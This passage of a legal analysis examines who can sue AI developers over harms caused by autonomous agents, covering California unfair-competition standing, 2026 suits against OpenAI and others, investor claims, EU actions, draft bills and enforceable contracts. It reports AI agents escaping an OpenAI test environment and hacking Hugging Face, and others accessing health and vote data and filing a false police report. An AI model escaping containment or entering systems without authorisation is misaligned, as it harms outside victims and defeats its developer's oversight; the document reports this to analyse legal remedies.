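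Until 2004, almost anybody could bring such a case on behalf of the public. Voters then approved Proposition 64, after complaints about lawyers who sued small businesses without an injured client. A private claimant must now have suffered an injury and lost money or property as a result of the practice. The state's Supreme Court explained in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.* (2023) that an organisation must show its own loss, not just its members' losses.

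In that case, the health insurer Aetna had a policy against doctors who sent patients to providers outside its network. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, said its staff had put aside other work and spent at least 200 hours responding to the policy. The court accepted that an organisation's spending on such a response can count as lost money or property. Severson's *California Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of California, Inc* gives the conditions: the organisation must have a genuine mission that predates the dispute, the practice must threaten that mission, and the spending must be independent of the UCL lawsuit and preparations for it. According to Justia's *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc*, the court found only that the association had enough evidence to go to trial.

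The last condition stops an organisation from creating its own injury by paying a lawyer. Midpage's *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc* notes a 2015 case, *Two Jinn v. Government Payment Service*, in which an appeal court refused to count the cost of a company's investigations to produce evidence for its lawsuit.

The ruling on Aetna is hard to reconcile with the federal ruling on mifepristone a year later. A developer could argue that California should now follow the federal courts, because the text of Proposition 64 mentions the standing requirements of the US Constitution. California trial judges must still follow the state's Supreme Court, so this argument would have its best chance on a late appeal. Moving the case to federal court would not help the developer much either, because a federal judge who finds that the claimant lacks federal standing must normally send the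 case back to state court.

Private claimants cannot get damages under the UCL. They can get only an injunction or restitution, meaning the return of money that the defendant took from them. The freight company would have standing because it lost money, but the developer never took any of that money. The company could therefore get an injunction to disconnect the test machine but would recover none of its $2 million.

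### LASST's suit against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. It alleges that OpenAI violated California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face*). Only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can sue under that law, so LASST is relying on the alleged violation to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that, as far as LASST knows, no AI agent has hacked LASST itself.

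LASST therefore needs the Aetna ruling. LASST's mission is to make AI and other technologies safer, and agents breaking into computers could plausibly threaten that mission. A judge would also want to know that LASST had this mission before the dispute.

LASST's loss is small but probably large enough for standing. Its complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), alleges that staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" from other projects to inform regulators, civil society and the public about the incident and to give three briefings. If "dozens" means 40 hours and an hour of staff time costs $50, the loss is $2,000. California's Supreme Court has accepted much smaller losses, such as those of people who bought door locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A."

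It is less clear whether the briefings are the kind of response to OpenAI's conduct that standing requires. The medical association was helping doctors whom Aetna's policy directly threatened, whereas LASST was telling other people about an attack that had already happened. OpenAI can argue that such briefings are an advocacy group's ordinary work. LASST's best answer is that it had planned to spend those hours on something else, so it should be ready to name the projects it put off.

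LASST may find it harder than the medical association did to show that its spending was separate from the lawsuit, because litigation is a large part of its work. If its staff prepared a briefing in August to explain the incident to regulators, those hours should count. But OpenAI could compare the hours to the investigation costs in *Two Jinn* if staff prepared the briefing in late September from research for the complaint.

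Even with standing, LASST would have to prove that OpenAI "knowingly" gained access to Hugging Face's systems, although a new state law, AB 316, bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* also quotes LASST's broader argument that it is "a fundamentally unfair business practice" for OpenAI to leave others to bear the harm from its unsafe decisions. A court could in principle accept that argument without finding a violation of the anti-hacking law.

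LASST seeks an injunction rather than damages. The order would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, directly or through its agents. To show that the problem may recur, LASST points to other incidents, including an attack in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The word "knowingly" could weaken the order, because an engineer who leaves a connection open by mistake does not know that an agent will use it. An order requiring disconnected test machines and a signed inspection record would be narrower but easier for a judge to enforce.

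OpenAI's spokesperson called the incident serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit". Press reports up to mid-November 2026 mention no ruling on LASST's standing, so its allegations remain untested.

Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, said he acted because Hugging Face had indicated that it would not sue and had agreed to a takeover by the chipmaker Nvidia. Victims of AI agents will often be technology companies that buy from, sell to or work with the developer responsible, and they could lose more in business by suing than they would recover in damages. If only the direct victim has standing, the developer can sometimes avoid a lawsuit by staying on good terms with one company.

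LASST's approach might also work for safety commitments. Under SB 53, breaking a published framework is unlawful, so an organisation with its own financial loss could try to borrow that violation through the UCL. The developer would reply that SB 53 reserves enforcement to the Attorney General, but the wording reserves only the civil penalty, and the organisation would be seeking an injunction. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's Supreme Court allowed a UCL claim based on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed that law's private right of action. The court said that such a claim can proceed unless the legislature has barred it. It is uncertain whether SB 53 bars one, and a good test case could help outsiders more than LASST's hacking claim.

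### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits made a far larger demand under the UCL. They asked the court to freeze development of new advanced models and to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, names companies in the Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX groups, and Whitmer is among the plaintiffs' lawyers. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Meta declined to comment and the other developers did not immediately respond.

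The plaintiffs quote the developers' leaders on the danger of human extinction. This may persuade a judge that the issue is serious, but a future catastrophe is not a loss of money or property. Hayes's *Nonprofits Allege OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic Can't Control Their AI* reports that, for standing, the groups rely on the allegation that they had to move money and staff away from planned projects to deal with "near-daily crises" caused by AI. If a judge accepts this, the groups will avoid the problem that defeated Hunt, because each will have a loss of its own and not just a share in a risk to everybody.

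The four groups may not be equally well placed. Public Citizen has campaigned for consumers since 1971 and can probably identify other work it postponed. The Alliance for Secure AI can easily show that dangerous AI threatens its mission, but may find it harder to argue that warning people about AI diverted it from its normal activities.

The nonprofits also have to link their losses to each developer. LASST can point to one incident and one company. The four incidents at the start of the nonprofits' complaint involve OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents: an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico, access to an Australian health database, a false report to police in Philadelphia, and access to vote data behind a paywall in Georgia. If the groups spent their time on these, Meta could reasonably argue that it did not cause the expense. They could answer that they were responding to the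 way the whole industry develops models, but the broader the practice, the harder it is to show that one company's part in it cost them anything.

The groups face another difficulty with their claim that the developers' practices create a public nuisance. In California, a private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only after suffering a special injury, different from the public's. The groups may hope that if they treat the nuisance as an unfair or unlawful business practice, they will have to show only the loss of money or property that the UCL requires. The developers will probably argue that this evades the special-injury requirement.

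Even with standing, the groups would be asking a trial judge to stop much of an industry when their own loss is a few salaries. California law does not limit an injunction to the size of the claimant's loss, and a judge may forbid a practice to protect the public. But judges can also decline UCL cases that would require them to settle complicated economic policy, and a request for a national freeze on AI development could well be such a case. A narrower order, such as one to stop hacking tests on connected machines, would be easier to justify from the incidents in the complaint.

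### State attorneys general don't need an injury

Four days later, on 16 November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in the same court, under the same statute and over the same Hugging Face incident as LASST. The UCL lets him sue for the people of the state without showing that anyone lost money. Lecher reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that the Attorney General wants civil penalties as well as changes to OpenAI's business practices.

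Not having to prove an injury helps the Attorney General with standing and also with his allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its testing. A private claimant making that argument under the UCL would normally have to show reliance on the misleading statements, and LASST can hardly say that it trusted OpenAI's safety policy and lost money as a result. The Attorney General can focus on whether the statements were likely to deceive the public.

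The UCL caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. The maximum would be $1.75 million if it counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack as one violation, and far higher if it counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. Hugging Face would not receive any of the penalty. The overlap between the suits may also hurt LASST, since a judge might see little need for a private injunction once the state is seeking a stronger one. But the Attorney General can settle or drop his case at any time, and a private claimant with standing could still pursue its own.

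Other states are suing mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued in June 2026 and asked the court in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The Hindustan Times reported on 12 November that the court had not yet ruled on that request. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares the separate but coordinated suits filed on 14 October by Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. These states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. Iowa adds a claim over the testing of autonomous agents. All eight want penalties and a court order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

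### Companies and people with direct losses

A hacked company has the strongest standing of any private claimant, but it still needs a law that covers what happened. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims of hacking sue. However, it requires intent, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. The freight company would also have to satisfy the Californian act's "knowingly" requirement.

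Negligence requires no intent, but American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses. The freight company should therefore emphasise the damage to its servers and data, and present its lost business as a consequence of that damage. If the agent had only slowed the booking system for a day, the company might have standing but no good claim.

Under *TransUnion*, whether a person whose data an agent has copied can sue in federal court may depend on where the data went. Suppose the agent copied customers' home addresses from the freight company's database. A customer would have a good argument for standing if the agent had posted the addresses online or a criminal had used them. If the addresses went into a test log that nobody ever opened, the developer would argue that they were like the 6,332 credit files that never left TransUnion. Courts have not settled whether an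 AI agent's reading of the data counts as disclosure to an outsider.

The customer may have an easier claim against the freight company. California's privacy statute lets consumers claim roughly $100 to $800 each when thieves take certain unencrypted personal data because a business failed to keep it reasonably secure. A name with a social security number would qualify, but a home address alone would not. The statute is aimed at the business that held the data, so the freight company can be sued even though it was the rogue agent's first victim.

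People who allege physical harm have little trouble establishing standing. Bernard and Hendrix report that on 14 October, after a dozen earlier suits, Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more in San Francisco for individuals who say OpenAI's products harmed them or a family member. Their difficulty will be proving that a product was defective or OpenAI was careless, and that this caused the harm.

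### Investors

An investor can sue over a misleading safety statement without having been harmed by AI. Under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, the investor must show that the company made an important false statement knowingly or recklessly, that the investor relied on it when buying or selling shares, and that its falsehood caused the investor to lose money on them. Judges often presume reliance when shares trade on an efficient market, because the price is supposed to reflect what the company has said.

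The rules are stricter for a company selling shares to the public for the first time. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes it liable for important false statements in its registration statement, even if the errors were honest. The usual protection for forward-looking statements does not apply to an initial public offering. A promise such as "we will not deploy above threshold T without safeguards S" would therefore be riskier in the registration statement than on a website.

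Anthropic was still preparing such an offering in November 2026. The nonprofits cite the second amendment to its registration statement, dated 10 November, in which the company warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the insurance industry to cover. Anthropic could not complete the sale until the US Securities and Exchange Commission declared the statement effective.

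A candid warning like this protects the company, because investors can't easily complain that it hid the risk. But a warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors proceed against Google's parent, Alphabet, because the company had referred back to general warnings about security flaws without disclosing one it had already found. A developer that warns that its agents "could" enter outside systems, when its own records show that they have, would risk a similar suit.

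Suppose an investor buys 1,000 shares at $100 each and the price falls to $80 when the developer admits that its test machines were routinely online. The investor may be able to claim up to $20,000. The freight company gets nothing from this claim, and might find it harder to collect damages from a developer that has just paid its shareholders. Securities suits can deter false statements, but they are a poor way to compensate people harmed by AI systems. They also don't address broken promises that investors don't care about.

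Anthropic and OpenAI's main company are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such companies to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce that balance. In a company worth $1 trillion, that is $20 billion worth of shares. Once the shares are listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough. A listing would therefore let a fairly small investment fund bring a claim about the public benefit, but the freight company still could not because it owns no shares.

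### Representative actions in the European Union

European law gives consumer organisations something close to the standing that American nonprofits are trying to establish from the staff hours they have spent. Article 110 of the AI Act lets approved organisations bring collective actions under Directive 2020/1828 on representative actions.

The organisation does not need to have suffered a loss itself. To get an injunction, it does not have to prove that any consumer has lost money or that the business acted intentionally or carelessly. A consumer group could therefore ask a court to stop a developer from breaking its duties under the Act before anyone was hurt. Hunt's lack of a personal injury would not have mattered if an approved organisation had brought such a case.

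The organisation must, however, identify a breach of the Act, so a broken promise in a blog post is not enough. It must also show a connection to consumers, which is easier for a chatbot than for an internal hacking test that damaged a freight company. An advocacy group also needs approval before it can sue. A group that wants to sue in another member state must generally be a nonprofit, have done at least a year of public work on consumer protection, and be independent of businesses with an interest in the case.

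Compensation is harder to get than an injunction. The directive allows organisations to seek it for consumers, but only where another EU or national law gives those consumers a right to it, and the AI Act does not. People whose personal data an agent exposed might have a claim under the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers financial and emotional harm. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough. They would still have to show that the regulation makes the developer responsible for handling the data, which is far from obvious when an agent took the data during a test.

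### Five claimants compared

The table applies these rules to five claimants after a breach like the one in the freight company's case. A claimant who has standing may still lose the case.

| Claimant | US federal court | California's UCL | European Union | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked company | Standing is clear | Standing, but no damages | National liability law; no consumer action under the AI Act | Proving intent or carelessness, and wanting to sue a business partner |
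| Person whose data was exposed | Likely standing if outsiders saw or misused the data; doubtful otherwise | Standing only with lost money or property | Possible claim under data protection law, alone or through an approved organisation | Showing harm beyond the copying itself |
| Advocacy group | Probably no standing if it only spent money on advocacy | Possible standing under the Aetna ruling | Injunction, if a member state has approved it to protect consumers | Separating its response from its ordinary work and its lawsuit |
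| Shareholder | Standing after a loss on the shares | Doubtful, since an appeal court has excluded securities trades | National securities law, not the AI Act | Proving that a safety statement was false and affected the price |
| Member of the public facing only a risk | No standing unless the harm is imminent and personal | No standing without lost money or property | No consumer action alone; an approved organisation might sue | Sharing the risk with everybody else |

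## Creating new rights to sue

The freight company has standing but no claim that clearly fits its loss. A legislature could create such a claim by enacting a private right of action, and developers could create one by signing a contract that outsiders may enforce.

### Choices in drafting a statute

The Clean Water Act of 1972 allows citizen suits, in which people can sue a polluter for breaking the act if the polluter harms their interests. They must first give 60 days' notice to the polluter, the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency. They cannot sue if either government is already diligently pursuing the polluter in court. A judge may order the polluter to stop and to pay a penalty, which can exceed $60,000 a day for each violation. The penalty goes to the US Treasury, not to the people who sued.

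The False Claims Act rewards people who expose fraud against the federal government. A whistleblower files a complaint in secret, and the Department of Justice has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over the case. A defendant who loses generally pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower usually gets 15% to 25% of the money if the government takes over and 25% to 30% if it does not. In a $10 million fraud, a whistleblower who won without the government could earn at least $7.5 million. Whistleblowers filed 979 such suits in the year to September 2024.

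The drafter of an AI statute must decide who may sue and whether they must have suffered an injury. A right for "anyone whose computer systems a model enters without permission" would cover the freight company. A right for "any resident" would be much broader, but federal courts would still turn away residents without a concrete injury. The False Claims Act avoids this problem by giving the whistleblower part of the government's own claim, an arrangement the Supreme Court accepted in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000). California could similarly let an employee or a safety group sue for the state's penalty under SB 53. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act unconstitutionally give private people the powers of federal officers, and the government appealed. The judge's reasoning would not apply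 to a state version of the law.

Notice gives a developer time to fix a breach before anyone sues. This works well when a test machine is online but has caused no damage. Once an agent has corrupted the booking system, disconnecting the machine doesn't help the freight company. In *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court held that citizen suits under the Clean Water Act cannot rest only on past violations. If a legislature copied this rule, a developer could avoid a suit by disconnecting the machine the morning after the attack. A better rule might allow ten days to fix a harmless breach and none for a breach that has already hurt someone.

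Giving priority to the public enforcer prevents two suits over the same penalty, but officials may settle for too little or lose interest. The Department of Justice can even have a case dismissed over the objection of the whistleblower who brought it. It would make sense to give an attorney general 60 days to take over a claim for a penalty but to leave the victim's claim for damages alone, because the state won't pay for the victim's losses, such as a freight company's repair bill.

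Actual damages suit the freight company, which can document its $2 million loss. Suppose the agent also copied the addresses of 100,000 customers. Most of them could not prove any financial loss, so a right to actual damages would be worth almost nothing to them. Fixed damages of $1,000 each would cost the developer $100 million. A California chatbot law signed in October 2025 lets people harmed by a violation claim the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*. A Senate bill on data misuse, summarised in PolicyRisk's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*, adds a third measure of three times the profit from the misuse. That could deter a profitable breach even if each victim lost very little.

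Americans normally pay their own lawyers even when they win. If the freight company spent $600,000 on its case, it would keep only $1.4 million of its damages, and no customer would hire a lawyer to recover $1,000. A statute can make a losing developer pay the claimant's reasonable fees. It can also encourage people who lost nothing to sue by giving them a share of the penalty. An engineer who knew that colleagues routinely left test machines online would be an ideal claimant, but 25% of SB 53's maximum penalty is only $250,000, which may not be enough to risk a career for. False Claims Act rewards work partly because the sums are large. The act might already cover a developer that sold a model to a federal agency and lied about a safety measure that mattered to the purchase.

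### Three AI bills

Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. Hawley and Senator Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Neither had become law by the start of December 2026, and both will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so new versions may have better prospects, although Durbin is retiring. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published the ARCH Act, a template for state legislatures, in July 2026.

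The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) would treat AI systems as products and let claimants sue developers over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect. An express warranty includes any material "promise, or description relating to a covered product", so a published safety commitment might count as one. The claimant would have to prove that the product did not match the promise and that this caused the harm. The bill does not expressly require proof that the claimant read or relied on the promise.

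The freight company might still have no case. The bill defines claimants to include companies, and the heading of its main section mentions harm to businesses, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The official summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, refers more loosely to "private actors". The rules on defects also look at a product's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", and the model that attacked the freight company was in an internal test. The warranty rule does not contain those words, but a developer could argue that a promise about test machines describes its own conduct, not the product. Congress could solve both problems by adding "companies" to the list of claimants and "testing" to the list of relevant times.

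The bill might also let victims rely on SB 53 in lawsuits. A product that violates an applicable safety statute would automatically count as defective for the risks the statute addresses. A claimant could argue that SB 53 is such a statute, though the developer would reply that it regulates companies' risk management, not products. The bill would cover suits filed after its enactment even if the harm occurred earlier. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* warns that this raises due process questions.

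The AI Agent Accountability Act deals more directly with the freight company's case. It would extend the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack, but failed to build reasonable safeguards. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could sue to stop offences.

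The existing hacking act gives a civil claim to victims who lose at least $5,000, so the freight company could probably use it to sue over the new offences as well. But it rules out civil claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, and a developer would cite that exception if a victim sued over missing safeguards. The sponsors should state that the exception does not apply to agents.

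The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* relies on strict liability, which is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. A victim would not have to show that the developer had broken any commitment, and the developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted autonomously. But the right to sue would belong only to people suffering "catastrophic harm", which means at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage within a year.

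The freight company's $2 million loss would count only as part of a much larger total. If agents caused $2 million in property damage to each of 600 companies, the total would be $1.2 billion and all 600 could presumably sue, but if only 400 companies had such losses, the total would be $800 million and none could. The wording is also awkward, because no single person suffers 100 deaths. A legislature adopting the bill should say "any person harmed in a catastrophic event".

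| | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private claimants | Individuals and classes of individuals | Hacking victims, probably through the existing act | Victims of catastrophic harm, alone or as a class |
| What they must prove | Carelessness, a broken warranty or a defect, and resulting harm | A reckless operator or a developer without reasonable safeguards, and resulting loss | That a frontier model caused the harm |
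| Money for claimants | Damages, restitution or other compensation | Proven losses under the existing act | Damages, with no fixed amount |
| Legal fees | Claimants may recover them | No provision in the existing act | No provision |
| Time limit | Four years from discovery | Two years under the existing act | Six years from discovery |
| Freight company's prospects | Doubtful unless Congress adds companies | Good against a reckless operator | None unless the disaster is much larger |

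Neither the AI LEAD Act nor the ARCH Act requires notice, allows time to cure, gives the public enforcer priority or shares penalties with private claimants. These omissions are understandable because both acts address harm that has already happened. For the same reason, neither would let an outsider force a developer to disconnect its test machine before an agent escaped.

Other proposals are less developed. Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act, still a draft when she presented it on 7 October, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Senator Blackburn's draft of March 2026 has liability rules similar to those in the AI LEAD Act, but Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) notes that it would also override some state AI laws.

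No federal statute yet overrides state rights to sue over AI. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its bar on "new substantive obligations", a state could argue that letting victims sue over an existing duty creates a remedy, not an obligation, but a developer would probably challenge that argument. Trahan, the sponsor who wants more protective state laws to survive, had not released the full wording of that change by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A judge may therefore have to decide whether a state law with the same duties but more people entitled to sue is "more protective". The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic has circulated a competing bill that would also override certain state laws.

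### Rights created by contract

A third-party beneficiary is someone outside a contract who may enforce it because the parties meant to benefit them. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), California's Supreme Court set out three requirements. The outsider must stand to benefit from the contract, providing that benefit must have been a motivating purpose of the parties, and a lawsuit must fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. An employee had sued her employer's payroll company over unpaid wages. She would have gained from accurate payroll work, but the court rejected her contract claim because the employer had hired the company for the employer's own benefit.

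The freight company would face the same difficulty with a contract between the developer and a bank. Even if the developer had promised to test its models on disconnected machines, the bank probably wanted a reliable model and was not thinking of protecting a freight company. Developers are also unlikely to volunteer such protection. Dickinson Wright describes new terms from one large AI provider that make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

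Courts are especially reluctant to give outsiders rights under government contracts, since almost every such contract benefits the public in some way. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug manufacturers had signed agreements with the federal government to limit the prices they charged certain clinics and hospitals. The county, which ran some of these facilities, sued over alleged overcharging. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected its claim because the agreements only repeated the manufacturers' existing statutory duties, and Congress had given the facilities no right to sue under that statute. The Court also worried that many separate lawsuits would interfere with the government's management of the programme.

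If developers signed contracts with New York that repeated their duties under the RAISE Act, they could make the same argument, and it would be stronger because the act expressly rules out a private right of action. A drafter can reduce the risk that this argument succeeds by having developers promise more than the statute requires and stating plainly who may enforce the promise.

The Bangladesh Accord on factory safety avoided the problem by making the enforcers parties to the contract. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Clothing brands then signed a five-year agreement with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. More than 200 brands eventually joined. The brands promised to make their suppliers accept independent inspections and repair dangerous factories, and to negotiate commercial terms that made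 the repairs affordable. Disputes went first to a committee of brand and union representatives, and then to binding arbitration if either side appealed.

In 2016, the unions took two brands to arbitration, alleging that the brands had not made suppliers finish repairs on time or helped to make the work affordable. The arbitrators ruled in 2017 that they could hear the cases. Both brands settled before a final decision, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories. The brands' names stayed confidential.

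The unions had staff in Bangladesh, access to inspection results and enough money to bring a case, which an individual worker would have lacked. A network of hospitals, software services and other likely victims of AI agents could play a similar role, but it would need leverage to get developers to sign an enforceable agreement. The brands signed after a disaster had turned public opinion against them, but six technology companies responded to a summer of AI break-ins with a White House Accord that nobody can enforce. Insurers or cloud providers might have more leverage, since they could refuse to serve developers who would not sign.

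A clause based on the Bangladesh model, but open to outsiders who have not signed, might look like this in outline:

> Developer Inc. and the other signatories intend the promises in Annex A to benefit the following outsiders, who may enforce them in their own names. Anyone whose computer systems a Developer Inc. model enters without permission may claim compensation for the resulting loss and seek an order to stop the breach. The organisations named in Annex B may seek such an order but not damages. An outsider will give ten days' notice of a claim, except where damage has occurred or is about to occur. Developer Inc. will hand over the relevant test and inspection records within those ten days. The outsider may then take the dispute to three independent arbitrators, whose decision will bind both sides and be public. If the outsider wins, Developer Inc. will pay the outsider's reasonable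 legal costs. No change to this contract will affect a claim over an event that happened before the change.

The freight company would qualify because it fits the clause's description, even though the parties had not heard of it when they signed. The organisations in Annex B could bring claims before anyone was hurt, and because they could not claim damages, they would have little reason to bring weak cases in the hope of a settlement. The other signatories might be customers, insurers or rival developers, as long as each gives something in return for Developer Inc.'s promise. An outsider who enforces the clause would normally have to do so through arbitration, which is a good reason to make the arbitrators' decisions public.

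### The case for private suits

People outside government sometimes know more than officials. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers, not a regulator, linked the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents. A hacked company has its own server logs, and an engineer may know that a safeguard was never implemented. Private suits can also be filed quickly. LASST sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in seven weeks before California's Attorney General did. However, the Attorney General could demand information before suing, and his complaint rested on much more evidence.

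Public agencies also have limited budgets. If an attorney general had to spend $3 million on technical experts to win a $1 million penalty, they might choose to spend the money on a consumer fraud case instead. The freight company would make a different calculation because it is trying to recover its own $2 million. *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, from Senator Hawley's office, quotes Senator Blumenthal arguing that people need their own legal tools, "not relying on government enforcement alone".

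Officials may also be unwilling to act for political reasons. In Utah, a Republican legislator's bill would have required safety plans and given whistleblowers a right to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". At least ten states did sue OpenAI in 2026, but elections can change an office's priorities. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained attorney general offices in five states, including Iowa and Kansas, which had sued OpenAI weeks earlier. The new attorneys general may continue those cases or drop them.

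### The case against, and the replies

*Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper by Goldberg and Hansen for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that only governments should enforce AI regulations. Its main example is Illinois's law on biometric data such as fingerprints. In 2019, the state's Supreme Court allowed people to sue over a violation without proving any further harm. Cases rose from 9 in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after it, and to more than 200 in the next. The restaurant chain White Castle faced potential liability of $17 billion because each fingerprint scan by 9,500 employees could count as a separate violation.

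This is a strong argument against careless drafting of fixed damages, but a weaker one against private suits in general. Illinois amended its law in 2024 to allow one recovery per person instead of one per scan. At $1,000 per employee, White Castle's liability for careless violations would be $9.5 million. An AI statute could include the same limit from the start.

Goldberg and Hansen also say that lawyers gain more than their clients, citing a study in which plaintiffs in biometric class actions received $506 on average and lawyers received $11.5 million. These figures do not show that the lawyers took nearly everything, because they compare one person's payment with the lawyers' fee for a whole group. If a group had 50,000 members, they would receive $25.3 million in total, and the lawyers' $11.5 million would be about 31% of the combined sum. That fee is still large, and a judge should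 be able to reduce it.

Most of the paper's criticism concerns suits by people who have suffered no injury. Goldberg and Hansen accept that injured people should be able to seek compensation, so the criticism barely applies to the AI LEAD and ARCH bills, which both require harm. It applies more strongly to a statute that pays private groups a share of penalties. Both sides have money at stake. Goldberg and Hansen work for Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies, while the head of the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' group, praised the AI LEAD Act in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*.

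Goldberg and Hansen's claim that injured people already have adequate remedies is harder to accept. Keith reported in *Panel* (2026) that legal experts at a congressional panel in October 2026 warned that liability may be difficult to establish when nobody intended an agent's harmful action. The freight company faces this problem. Goldberg and Hansen are more persuasive on minor breaches. They cite California's privacy law, under which 75% of the companies that received a notice from the Attorney General corrected the violation. A short period to fix harmless breaches would preserve that benefit while still letting victims sue.

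Private suits can also produce inconsistent rulings. A judge in Texas might rule that a test machine behind a software firewall is "disconnected", while a judge in California might require an unplugged cable. A developer can meet the stricter standard, but it cannot know in advance what that standard will be. More precise duties would reduce the problem, as would sending all claims under a contract to one group of arbitrators. Appeals can settle many of the remaining disagreements, but they may take years.

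Developers may become less candid if every record of a failed inspection could help somebody sue them. American evidence law offers some protection, since a claimant generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was careless. A developer can therefore disconnect its machines after an accident without admitting fault, but the rule does not protect its incident report. A legislature could also halve the penalty for a developer that warned affected outsiders within three days. It should not reduce actual damages in the same way, because the injured party would then bear part of the loss.

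## Tracing an incident to a model and its developer

The freight company may be able to tell from its records that an intruder corrupted the booking system, but probably not whose model it was, so it may not know whom to sue. Technical attribution requires establishing whether an AI system carried out the attack, which model and which version it was, who was running it, and what instructions it had.

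The answers can lead to different defendants and different claims. If a criminal used a developer's public model to attack the freight company, knowing the model's name would help the company identify the developer but not the criminal. The version matters because, during a test, a developer may switch off safeguards that it promises for the public product. The instructions matter because a claimant under an anti-hacking law often has to prove what somebody knew or intended.

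### How the Hugging Face attack was traced

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began a round of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the agents escaped from the test environment, and between 11 and 13 July about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that a system of autonomous AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was responsible. It thought the attacker had used either a commercially hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Both guesses were wrong, because the agents ran mostly on an unreleased model inside OpenAI.

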